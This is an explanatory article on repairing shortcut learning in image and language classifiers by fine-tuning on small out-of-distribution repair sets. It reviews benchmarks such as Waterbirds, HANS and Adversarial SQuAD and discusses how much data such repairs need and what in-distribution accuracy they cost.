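# Fine-tuning on a small set of out-of-distribution examples to repair shortcut failures: how much data helps and what it costs in in-distribution accuracy

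## What a shortcut failure is and how the repair is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through layers of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's labels agree with the ones people gave to a set of examples. If nearly every waterbird in the training photographs has water behind it, a network can do very well by recognising the water rather than the bird. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. One way to correct a network that depends on a shortcut is to train it a little longer on a few hundred or a few thousand examples where the cue gives the wrong answer. Whether this is worth doing depends on how many examples it takes and how much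 accuracy the network loses on ordinary photographs.

Developers usually start from a network that has been pretrained on a very large general dataset. For images this is often ImageNet, a database of more than a million labelled photographs; for text, the network may learn to predict missing words in books and web pages. Developers then fine-tune the network by training it further on a smaller labelled dataset for the task. The network often learns shortcuts during this stage, and the extra training used to repair them is a second round of fine-tuning.

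### Why an ordinary test misses the problem

Researchers usually shuffle the labelled examples, train a model on most of them and test it on the rest. The test examples are then in-distribution: they come from the same source as the training examples and share their regularities, including accidental ones. Examples from a source with different regularities are out-of-distribution. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on in-distribution tests but fail on out-of-distribution ones. The word is also commonly used for the cue that such a rule relies on. In the paper's toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with that layout,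 but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape. It had learned to use location instead of shape, which was the core feature, meaning the property people intend the label to track. An in-distribution test could not have revealed this, because both rules give the same answer on every image in such a test.

Waterbirds is the standard image benchmark for shortcut failures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Bird type and background define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained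 a network in the usual way, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

Those two figures are compatible because the average gives little weight to waterbirds on land. The Waterbirds test set, unlike the training set, shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, so a plain average over it would not measure in-distribution accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of that data, so a network that gets 40% of them wrong loses less than half a point of average accuracy.

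### The same failure in text

Much of the research on repair uses natural language inference, a task in which a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels how they are related. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

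The example comes from the worker instructions for SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which was introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Paid online workers each saw a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label, which yielded 570,152 pairs. Captions cover a narrow range of English, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used the same method on ten genres, from fiction to telephone conversations, to make the 433,000 pairs of MultiNLI, introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. MultiNLI's training set and "matched" test set cover the same five genres, and its "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

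When workers write hundreds of thousands of false sentences to order, they fall into habits, such as adding "not" or "never" to contradict a premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched genres and 52.3% on the mismatched ones. The scores are close because changing the genre changes the sentences but not the workers' habits. Test data can therefore reveal a shortcut only if it breaks the link between that particular cue and the label.

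Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, broke the link between negation words and the "contradiction" label by adding "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis. These words are always true, so the correct label stays the same. The accuracy of the best of their six systems fell from 74.2% to 39.5%, where random guessing would score 33%.

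However, two networks can differ in whether they use a cue that is present in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, looked for surface cues in MultiNLI, edited each one out of sentence pairs while preserving the meaning, and checked whether the prediction changed. Nine of the ten cues they tested affected BERT, a widely used language model that Google released in 2018. Only six affected RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, and none of those six was a cue for contradiction.

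Word overlap is the other well-known cue in these datasets. When every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label is usually entailment, so a classifier can often predict the label while ignoring who did what to whom. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports 2,158 examples in MultiNLI's training data that fit this rule and 261 that contradict it. The 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks (premise "I don't care", hypothesis "I care"), and a classifier could handle those with a second shortcut based on negation.

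To find out whether classifiers had adopted the rule, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It is a challenge set, meaning a test set designed to expose one particular failure, and it covers three versions of the overlap rule:

- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any sentence made from its words. The rule wrongly infers "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor".
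- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken run of its words. The rule wrongly infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".
- Constituent: the premise entails any complete phrase in its grammatical structure. The rule wrongly infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

Each version has ten sentence templates, with 1,000 examples per template. The rule gives the right answer for five templates and the wrong answer for the other five. HANS has two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", with the second covering both contradiction and neutral. A classifier that always follows the rule therefore scores 100% on one half, zero on the other and 50% overall. McCoy and colleagues tested four models, including BERT, and found almost exactly this pattern. All four did well on MultiNLI and were nearly always right on the HANS examples where the rule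 works, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where it fails.

Newer networks can still learn the overlap shortcut. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned the small language models Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on samples of MultiNLI in which high or low overlap agreed with the label 99% of the time. Llama then scored 95.8% on test data where overlap always agreed with the label and 81.1% where the two were unrelated. Singh had made the bias much stronger than it is in the full dataset, so the result shows that these models can learn the shortcut but gives little evidence of how often they do.

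### The repair

Researchers first train a classifier in the usual way and record its in-distribution accuracy. They then look for a shortcut failure, either by reading through the classifier's mistakes or by guessing at a shortcut and writing a challenge set to test for it. Next they collect counterexamples, on which the shortcut points to the wrong label, and label them correctly. They train the classifier further on some of these, called the repair set, and hold out the rest so that a better score on them cannot come from memorised answers. They then test the repaired classifier on the held-out counterexamples and on in-distribution data. The best-known version of this procedure is in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019).

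A repair set that contains only counterexamples is risky. If every waterbird in it is on land and every landbird is on water, the background still predicts the label perfectly, but in reverse, and the network can learn to predict "waterbird" whenever it detects land. If the set contains all four combinations of bird and background in equal numbers, the background doesn't help predict the label. Similarly, a classifier fine-tuned only on the non-entailments in HANS would learn to reject every pair with high word overlap, including valid inferences.

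The further training can take several forms. The simplest is to continue training all the weights on the repair set alone. This is quick, but ordinary examples no longer influence the weights, so accuracy on them may fall. Merging avoids that by adding the repair set to the original training data. It takes a full-length training run, and it dilutes the repair set unless researchers repeat its examples or give them extra weight. For example, 500 examples added to MultiNLI's training set of 392,702 are 0.13% of the total. Last-layer retraining leaves most of the network unchanged. A classifier's earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of these to reach a decision. Researchers freeze the earlier layers and fit only a new last layer on a small balanced set. This can work because networks that depend on a shortcut have often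 learned the core feature too, as Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

### Two measurements

O is accuracy on the original, in-distribution test set, and C is accuracy on the challenge set. The subscript is the number of repair examples, so O₀ and C₀ are the accuracies before the repair, and Oₖ and Cₖ are the accuracies after training on k examples. Two quantities describe the outcome.

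Share of the gap closed = (Cₖ − C₀) / (O₀ − C₀)

Cost = O₀ − Oₖ

Suppose a hypothetical classifier scores 78% on the original test set and 50% on the challenge set, a gap of 28 points. After training on the repair set, it scores 76% and 71%. The challenge score rose by 21 points, so the repair closed 75% of the initial gap, while accuracy on the original test set fell by 2 points.

Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on the inputs the classifier will receive in use. If a fraction p of them resembles the challenge set and the rest resemble the original data, the repair changes overall accuracy by 21p − 2(1 − p) points, which is positive when p exceeds about 8.7%. Below that level, the repaired classifier makes more mistakes in total than the unrepaired one, although someone who cares most about the rare cases may still prefer it.

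Part of the drop in in-distribution accuracy may occur because the repair worked. The shortcut helps to predict the label on in-distribution data, so a classifier that stops using it loses some correct answers. Any further loss is forgetting, in which further training overwrites other things the network had learned. The measured drop combines the two losses.

The share of the gap closed becomes erratic when the initial gap is small. With a gap of 4 points, a chance movement of 1 point looks like a quarter of the repair. The share can also exceed 100% if the challenge examples are easier than the original ones once the shortcut is gone. It also treats the two accuracies as if they were on the same scale, although random guessing scores 33% on MultiNLI, which has three labels, and 50% on HANS, which has two. Image studies often use worst-group accuracy for C and the weighted average for O.

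### Why one training run is not enough

The random seed is a number that sets the starting values of any new weights and the order of the training examples, so changing it produces a somewhat different classifier. In-distribution scores show little of this difference. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights, varying only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's matched development set, the in-distribution test, but between 5% and 55% on the HANS examples where lexical overlap misleads. Scores varied even more, from 0% to 66%, on the subset of those examples where the subject and object swap places ("The doctor visited the lawyer", "The lawyer visited the doctor").

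The spread varied across HANS. Every model did badly on the cases where the subsequence rule misleads, scoring between 1% and 14%. Chance therefore matters most for the failures that some training runs happen to avoid.

This variation between seeds seriously affects how repairs are measured. Suppose a repair brings accuracy on the misleading overlap cases to 70%, with original accuracy at 84%. The repair has closed 82% of the gap if it started from the worst of the 100 models on these cases, but 52% if it started from the best. The standard deviation across the models was 12 points, so two unrepaired models with different seeds will typically differ by about 17 points. Testing the same model before and after its repair removes much of this noise. Merging usually rules out that comparison because the merged model comes from a separate training run, so results have to be averaged over many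 seeds. Measuring the loss of in-distribution accuracy also takes repeated runs, since the 100 models spanned 1.2 points on MultiNLI itself and a 1-point loss between a single pair of runs could be due to chance.

Repeating the fine-tuning may still understate the role of chance, since all 100 models shared one pretrained BERT. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, repeated the pretraining instead, which was feasible because their networks were small and their task artificial. They pretrained 278 networks on statements about the positions of cities, varying only the seed, and fine-tuned each to compute angles between lines joining cities. No fine-tuning example combined cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, but the out-of-distribution test examples did. The networks had nearly equal scores at the end of pretraining, yet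 their accuracy on this test ranged from 7% to 50%. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained networks with fourteen different seeds each, the results mostly stayed close to each network's earlier score. Few groups can pretrain a large model more than once, so even a repair study that averages over many fine-tuning seeds usually tests only one pretrained network.

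## What theory predicts about sample size and cost

Differences between training runs make the results of real repairs harder to interpret. A small calculation can exclude these differences by assuming that training always finds the most accurate rule for the examples it receives. The calculation then shows how that rule changes as counterexamples are added to the training data.

### A worked example

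Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and that a classifier has only two binary cues. The background, which is the shortcut, indicates the right label in 95% of photographs. The bird's visible shape, which is the core feature, indicates the right label in 92%, because some birds are small or half hidden. The cues are independent given the label, so the shape is no more likely to be wrong when the background is wrong.

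When the cues agree, the best rule is to output the label they share, so only the conflicts matter. Of 10,000 training photographs, 500 are counterexamples, and the shape is right in about 460 of those. In about 760 others, the shape is wrong and the background is right. Following the background in every conflict therefore gives 95% accuracy in distribution but 0% on counterexamples, while following the shape gives 92% in distribution.

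Merging more counterexamples into the training data shifts the balance. The shape is right in 92% of the new ones, so it takes 327 of them to make up the difference of 300:

| Background | Shape | Original data | Added | Merged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 8,740 | 0 | 8,740 |
| right | wrong | 760 | 0 | 760 |
| wrong | right | 460 | 301 | 761 |
| wrong | wrong | 40 | 26 | 66 |
| **Total** | | **10,000** | **327** | **10,327** |

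The background now predicts the correct label in 9,500 of 10,327 photographs, just under 92%, so classifying by shape becomes the most accurate rule. That rule scores 92% on both the original kind of data and counterexamples. The repair has closed 97% of the gap (92 of 95 points) and lowered accuracy on the original kind of data by 3 points.

Another thousand counterexamples would not change the best rule, because it already follows the shape whenever shape and background conflict. Predicting the opposite of what the background suggests would become the best rule only after about 108,750 additions, when the background would be right in under 8% of the merged data. Nobody merges that many, but for training on counterexamples alone, this reversed rule is best from the start, and it scores only 5% on the original data.

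The proportion of counterexamples matters, not just their number. A model retrained on a million new photographs would still rely on the background if only 5% of them were counterexamples, as in the original data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found the same dependence in real networks. Retraining the last layer did no better than ordinary training when the new data had the same balance of groups as the old, but it helped greatly when the groups were better balanced.

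### Why real curves are gradual

The switch is abrupt because the background's reliability is the same in every conflict in the example, and so is the shape's, so a single comparison of the two settles every conflict at once.

Suppose that half the photographs show the bird clearly, with the shape right 99% of the time, and half show it badly, with the shape right 85% of the time. The average is still 92%. If the classifier can tell clear views from bad ones, the best rule follows the shape in the clear views even before any repair, and it scores 97% in distribution and 49.5% on counterexamples. It switches to the shape in the bad views only when the background's reliability falls below 85%, which takes 1,177 added counterexamples. It then scores 92% on both kinds of data. In-distribution accuracy therefore drops by 5 points, more than when the shape was equally reliable in every photograph.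 If visibility varied continuously, accuracy on counterexamples would rise smoothly instead of jumping from one level to another.

The example also assumes that the reliability of each cue is known exactly and that the learner uses the rule with the fewest errors. Chance alone would move the threshold of 327 by about 30 from one training sample to another. Training a neural network changes its weights in small steps that make the correct labels more probable, rather than directly minimising the number of errors. It starts from weights that already favour the background, and developers may stop it before the network reaches the best rule. Experiments that plant a shortcut and vary the rate of counterexamples can measure how much these differences matter.

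### How many examples a repair needs

The example assumes that the classifier can recognise a bird's shape. Networks that depend on a shortcut have often learned the core feature too, so a repair may only have to change the weight on that feature. A few hundred examples can be enough for that.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, analysed this situation for a linear classifier fitted on top of a pretrained network. They kept d of the network's features and fitted the classifier to M labelled examples from the new distribution. Leaving out constants and a term for the confidence level, they showed that its error exceeds that of the best linear classifier on all the features by at most

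bias + √(d / M)

The second term is the error from fitting a small sample. Quadrupling the number of examples halves it, as does keeping a quarter as many features. The bias is the part of the best classifier that the retained features cannot express, and it doesn't depend on M. Once the bias dominates, more examples barely help. Chen and colleagues used the plentiful original data to choose their features. In tests with 4 to 256 new examples, this improved performance by 5–15% over fitting a classifier to all the features.

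A bound of this kind gives only a ceiling on the error. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the error itself for an idealised form of last-layer retraining. Each class is a Gaussian cloud of points, the two clouds are centred at distance s on either side of the origin, and both the number of features d and the number of examples n are large. For equally common classes and a squared loss, the error rate is

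Q( s²√(1 − δ) / √(δ + s²) ), where δ = d / n

and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. With s = 2 and 100 features, this gives an error of 9.1% for 200 examples, 4.6% for 400 and 3.0% for 1,000. It can never fall below 2.3%, so the step from 200 to 400 examples brings about two-thirds of all the improvement still available. When one class is rare, giving it extra weight can equalise the two error rates only if it has more than half as many examples as there are features. Stromberg and colleagues studied rare classes and not shortcuts, though their framework also allows weights on groups.

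Progress is much slower if the learner must work out the core feature from the rare examples themselves. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, assumed only that the data distributions vary smoothly. They proved that for any learning method there is some case in which its error exceeds the best possible by at least

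1 / (600 × n_min^(1/3))

where n_min is the number of examples from the minority group. Halving this takes eight times as many minority examples, and no amount of majority data lowers it. The values themselves are tiny (0.017 percentage points for 1,000 minority examples), so the informative part is the rate. In experiments on pairs of image classes, Chatterji and colleagues found that adding minority examples raised accuracy sharply while adding majority examples hardly did.

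The bound applies when the minority group is a rare label or when its inputs hardly overlap with the majority's. Shortcut problems are often easier, because a waterbird has much the same shape in front of either background and a model can learn that shape from the majority data. In the benchmark results that Chatterji and colleagues collected, majority data clearly mattered on MultiNLI, where discarding the surplus majority examples gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%, compared with 78.0% for the best method.

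### Unavoidable cost and forgetting

The 3 points lost in the worked example came from the shortcut, and no training method can keep them and also score 92% on counterexamples. A photograph with a background that suggests "waterbird" and a shape that suggests "landbird" looks the same in both kinds of data, so the classifier must give it the same answer in both. If the classifier follows the background in a fraction q of these conflicts, it scores 92 + 3q percent in distribution and 92 − 92q percent on counterexamples. Each point it keeps in distribution therefore lowers its accuracy on counterexamples by about 31 points.

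This argument fails if the classifier can distinguish the two kinds of data. A language model might learn to use the core feature only on the template sentences of a challenge set and keep using the shortcut everywhere else. Its accuracy on the original test would not fall, but it would still make shortcut errors on ordinary sentences.

The trade-off arises because the core feature is imperfect. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed that giving up a shortcut can reduce accuracy even when the core features determine the answer exactly. In their simplest example, the learner has to predict a number y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ from core features z₁ and z₂, and the shortcut is s = z₁ + αz₂. There is one training example, with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so it carries no information about z₂. The learner picks the smallest weights that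 fit, as measured by the sum of their squares:

- Without the shortcut, it puts weight 2 on z₁ and predicts 2z₁.
- With the shortcut, it puts weight 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, and so predicts 2z₁ + αz₂.

If α is 2, the model with the shortcut is right on every new input and removing the shortcut makes it worse, whereas removal helps if α is −2. Khani and Liang also proved that removal is not guaranteed to help even when the data are balanced so that shortcut and label are unrelated. This kind of loss comes from having too few examples to learn the core features, so it is avoidable in principle. Khani and Liang recovered most or all of it by training on additional unlabelled data, using the predictions of the model with the shortcut as a guide.

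Forgetting is a different process, and the worked example suggests how to detect it. Moving from background to shape changes the classifier's answer only when the two conflict, which happens in 12.2% of the original data, so new mistakes on photographs where both cues are right must have another cause. If in-distribution accuracy fell from 95% to 88% while the classifier moved fully to shape, losing the shortcut would account for 3 of the 7 points and forgetting could account for the other 4. Penalties that keep the weights close to their old values can recover some of those 4 points, but they can recover the other 3 only by bringing the shortcut back.

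Even a large drop in accuracy from forgetting may not mean that the network has lost what it knew. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a language model on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new ones whose answers overlapped only with those of the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and later declined slowly. The collapse occurred because the internal representations of all the old facts shifted in the same direction. This shift impaired recall but left the differences between the representations mostly intact, and subtracting it eliminated the collapse. The slow decline was lasting and came from changes to the representations of individual facts. When the new answers overlapped with both old sets, recall declined slowly without the collapse and recovery.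 If classifiers behave similarly, the accuracy drop measured soon after a repair could overstate the permanent damage, but the study tested recall of facts, not classification.

### When added examples improve accuracy on the original data

De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* that adding a few out-of-distribution examples to the training data can also reduce error on the original distribution, but that this error can rise as more are added.

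Their mathematical case has a single input number and two equally common classes. In the original data, the classes follow bell curves centred at −μ and μ. In the out-of-distribution data, both curves sit Δ further to the right. The learner receives n original and m out-of-distribution examples without knowing which are which. It computes the average of each class and puts its decision threshold halfway between the two averages. If μ and Δ are in units of the curves' standard deviation, its expected error on the original distribution is

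e = ½ [ Φ( (mΔ − (n + m)μ) / R ) + Φ( (−mΔ − (n + m)μ) / R ) ]

where R = √((n + m)(n + m + 1)) and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The best threshold is zero. The learner's threshold has variance 1/(n + m), which shrinks with every added example of either kind. But its average value is mΔ/(n + m), which moves away from zero as the out-of-distribution share grows. This displacement is the bias. The mean squared error of the threshold is the variance plus the squared bias:

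1/(n + m) + (mΔ/(n + m))²

At first the variance falls faster than the squared bias rises, and later the bias dominates.

De Silva and colleagues plotted the case n = 100 with class centres at ±5, a standard deviation of 10 and a shift of 1.6, so that μ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.16. They put the minimum error at m = 28 added examples. The formula gives a minimum nearer 24, but the curve is almost flat there. The whole effect is very small in this case. Error falls from 30.94% with no added examples to 30.93% at the minimum, rises above its starting value beyond about 64 added examples, and approaches 31.08% as m grows. The example proves that the pattern can occur, but not that it can be large enough to matter.

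De Silva and colleagues trained image networks on small datasets. In one experiment, they trained networks to tell birds from cats and added rotated images of both to the training data. Slightly rotated images reduced the error steadily. With larger rotations, the error fell and then rose, and at 60° and 135° it was higher with twenty rotated images per original than with fewer. Blurred images of frogs and horses had a similar effect, as did sketches when the task was to classify photographs of dogs, elephants and horses with only ten photographs per class. But adding ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, reduced the error throughout, though more slowly than adding the same number of extra CIFAR-10 images.

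Pretraining and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped and flipped copies) lowered the error overall but did not stop it from rising as out-of-distribution images accumulated. Weighting the two sources separately stopped the rise. This method minimises α times the average loss on the original data plus 1 − α times the average loss on the added data, with α chosen by search. In three CIFAR-10 experiments the best α was very close to 1 but never exactly 1, so even very different images helped slightly. De Silva and colleagues call the method impractical because it requires knowing which examples are out-of-distribution and having separate original data for choosing α. A developer repairing a known shortcut usually meets both requirements.

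The benefit fades when original data are plentiful, because little variance remains to remove. In the Gaussian case, the mean squared error of the threshold is lowest at about m = n/(2nΔ² − 1). With the same shift and n = 1,000 instead of 100, the best number of additions falls only from 24 to 20, but the improvement becomes about a hundred times smaller. De Silva and colleagues also saw the dip shrink or vanish with more original data, both for rotated digits and for a 40-class set of photographs and drawings. The dip can persist with more data if the task is hard, and they still found it at n = 500 when the two classes overlapped more. A classifier trained on all of MultiNLI probably has very little such variance left, so a few hundred merged counterexamples are unlikely to improve its in-distribution score.

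### When the data can reveal which cue is the shortcut

In the worked example, a learner cannot tell from the original 10,000 photographs that the background is a shortcut. The background predicts the label better than the other cue does, and more photographs from the same source would only confirm this. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what a learner needs to distinguish core features from a shortcut. They assumed data from several sources, called environments. The core features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the shortcut's relation to the label varies. The original data and a repair set can serve as two such environments, but Zhou and colleagues analysed learning from all environments together, not fine-tuning on one of them.

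In the main model, all variables are Gaussian and all relations are linear. The inputs have d dimensions, of which k carry the core features. If the shortcut is related to the label in the same way in every environment, no amount of data can identify the core dimensions. They can be identified, apart from rare coincidences, if the differences between environments cover every shortcut dimension. This takes at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of shortcut dimensions, so two environments would be enough for one shortcut dimension. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a single repair set could still expose several shortcuts if they vary in a structured way.

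The number of examples needed in each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E|γ²)

where |E| is the number of environments and γ measures how much the shortcut features differ between them. Well below this number, every method fails badly in some cases. Well above it, the best method's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Doubling γ cuts the requirement to a quarter, so a few sharply different sources can be worth more than many similar ones. The formula contains unknown constants, so it describes how the requirement scales and cannot tell a developer how many examples to collect.

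Even with enough data, finding the core direction may take too much computation to be practical. Zhou and colleagues constructed deliberately difficult cases where checking every candidate finds it from a moderate number of examples, but no fast algorithm can if a related search problem is as hard as they assume, which they did not prove. Fast methods do work under any of several conditions, such as when only a few input features matter or when each shortcut feature's correlation with the label visibly changes between environments. Zhou and colleagues think Waterbirds approximately meets the second of these conditions.

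Their experiments varied the amount of data and how much the environments differed. On ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is the shortcut, ordinary training reached 69% out-of-distribution accuracy with 500 images and 90% with 2,000. A network given the digits in grey, and so unable to use colour, reached 82% and 93%. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training rose from 62% with about 1,000 images to 74% with about 5,000. More data from similar environments did not make up for a lack of variety between them. With 2,000 ColoredMNIST images, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 54% when colour was equally reliable in every environment and 76% when its reliability differed widely.

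## Experiments that vary the number of examples on language challenge sets

Researchers can test predictions about sample size by fine-tuning copies of one classifier on progressively larger repair sets and plotting accuracy on both in-distribution and challenge data. Most published curves come from natural language inference, and a few from question answering. The networks in the 2019 and 2020 studies are long out of date, but later researchers adopted their methods, and some of the results still show how a high challenge score can be misleading.

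### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues meant their method more to diagnose why a classifier fails a challenge set than to repair the failure. The training data may have contained nothing similar, in which case fine-tuning on a few challenge examples should fix the problem. If the network is instead unable to handle such sentences, those examples should make little difference.

They tested two networks trained on MultiNLI. ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model) reads each sentence in order and then matches words across the pair. Decomposable attention also matches words but ignores their order. Both start from pretrained vectors for single words, whereas BERT has pretraining on running text. The challenge sets were five of the stress tests by Naik and colleagues:

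- Word overlap: every hypothesis ends with "and true is true".
- Negation: every hypothesis ends with "and false is not true".
- Length mismatch: every premise ends with "and true is true" five times over.
- Spelling errors: the sentences contain misspelled words.
- Numerical reasoning: the label depends on quantities. For example, a premise gives Tim 350 pounds of cement and the hypothesis gives him less than 750.

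Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 random examples from each set for repair and formed nested subsets, so the 100-example subset included the 5 examples in the smallest. Differences between sizes therefore came from the added examples rather than a fresh draw. They continued training on each subset alone and halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, whenever accuracy on MultiNLI's development set stopped improving. They stopped after five epochs (passes through the subset) without improvement. Using the original data to decide when to stop required no further challenge examples. They repeated the procedure with several initial learning rates and reported the one with the best challenge score.

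They distinguished three outcomes and drew a different inference from each:

- The gap closes and original accuracy holds. The original training data lacked variety, and the network could handle the challenge once it had seen some examples.
- Neither accuracy changes. The network itself has a weakness.
- Original accuracy falls, whether or not the challenge score rises. The two datasets conflict, perhaps because their labels occur in different proportions or because one contains a cue that the other lacks.

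On the word overlap and negation challenge sets, fine-tuning on 100 examples closed over 90% of ESIM's performance gap, and its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed high. MultiNLI's training set is more than 3,000 times larger than that. The decomposable attention model also recovered quickly. On the spelling error and length mismatch sets, the accuracy of both models barely changed.

The network may have learned less than Liu and colleagues' explanation of the quick recovery implies. The added phrase is the same in every example, so a network can succeed by learning to ignore those five or so words, and it may still treat "not" as a sign of contradiction everywhere else. Only a test on differently constructed sentences can show whether it does, as in later studies that added HANS examples to the training data.

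A flat curve is harder to interpret. ESIM scored only 2.5 points lower on length mismatch than on MultiNLI, so there was little to repair. The spelling result looks more like a real limitation. ESIM represents each word as a unit, which makes an unfamiliar spelling hard to relate to the correct one, so Liu and colleagues built a version that also takes letters as input. Its results followed a similar trend, which makes the word-level representation a less likely cause. The network might still learn to handle misspellings from more than 1,000 examples, since they vary far more than a fixed phrase does.

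### When the repair set has a shortcut of its own

On numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the entire gap for ESIM and 750 closed it for decomposable attention. Both networks also lost a substantial amount of accuracy on MultiNLI. At face value, ESIM had learned arithmetic from 100 pairs of sentences. Liu and colleagues thought this unlikely, and when they looked at the dataset they found that three rules label 82% of it correctly:

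1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 examples of the kind.
2. If the hypothesis contains one of those phrases, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664.
3. If only the premise contains one, answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of 3,697.

Applying these three rules doesn't require looking at any numbers. ESIM scores about 78% on MultiNLI, according to figures in Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*. A network that learned only the rules would therefore more than close the gap.

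The finding fits what Liu and colleagues inferred from the lost accuracy. Hypotheses containing "more than" are not especially likely to be neutral in MultiNLI, so a network that adopts the second rule will make new mistakes there. But the finding weakens their inference from a closed gap. If a hundred examples can teach rules like these, a high challenge score is evidence of a real repair only when the challenge set offers no easier way to score highly. The simplest example of an easier way is an unbalanced set of labels. Naik and colleagues' antonym test contains only contradictions, so a network can master it by always answering "contradiction", and Liu and colleagues left it out of their main analysis for that reason.

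Liu and colleagues suspected a similar problem in question answering. In SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a network reads a Wikipedia passage and picks out the words that answer a question. Jia and Liang built Adversarial SQuAD in 2017 by adding a distractor to the end of passages, a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. For example, one question is where Super Bowl 50 took place, and the passage ends with the invented sentence "Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago". Liu and colleagues tested two reading-comprehension networks, BiDAF and QANet. With 400 examples, BiDAF closed just over 60% of the gap but lost about 7 points on ordinary SQuAD, and QANet followed the same trend. The loss probably occurs because the distractor always comes last, so a network can learn to ignore the final sentence and then miss answers that appear there in ordinary passages.

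Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested this explanation by shuffling the sentences of each passage, which keeps the distractor but moves it around. They trained ELECTRA-small, a pretrained language model from 2020, for one epoch on 100 to 700 examples. They chose the examples at random, chose only those with a distractor, or chose the most ambiguous ones, meaning those on which the quality of the model's answers varied most from epoch to epoch in a trial run. The scores below are F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares some words with the correct one. TriviaQA is a separate set of trivia questions.

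| Repair set | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Shuffled | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 random examples | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| 700 with a distractor | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| 500 most ambiguous | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

The 700 random examples added 10.3 points on Adversarial SQuAD but only 4.9 on the shuffled version, so about half of the improvement seems to depend on the distractor's position. In line with this, the score on shuffled passages levelled off and then fell as the random repair set grew. It kept rising with the other two ways of choosing examples, but the final gain was still much smaller on shuffled passages than on unshuffled ones.

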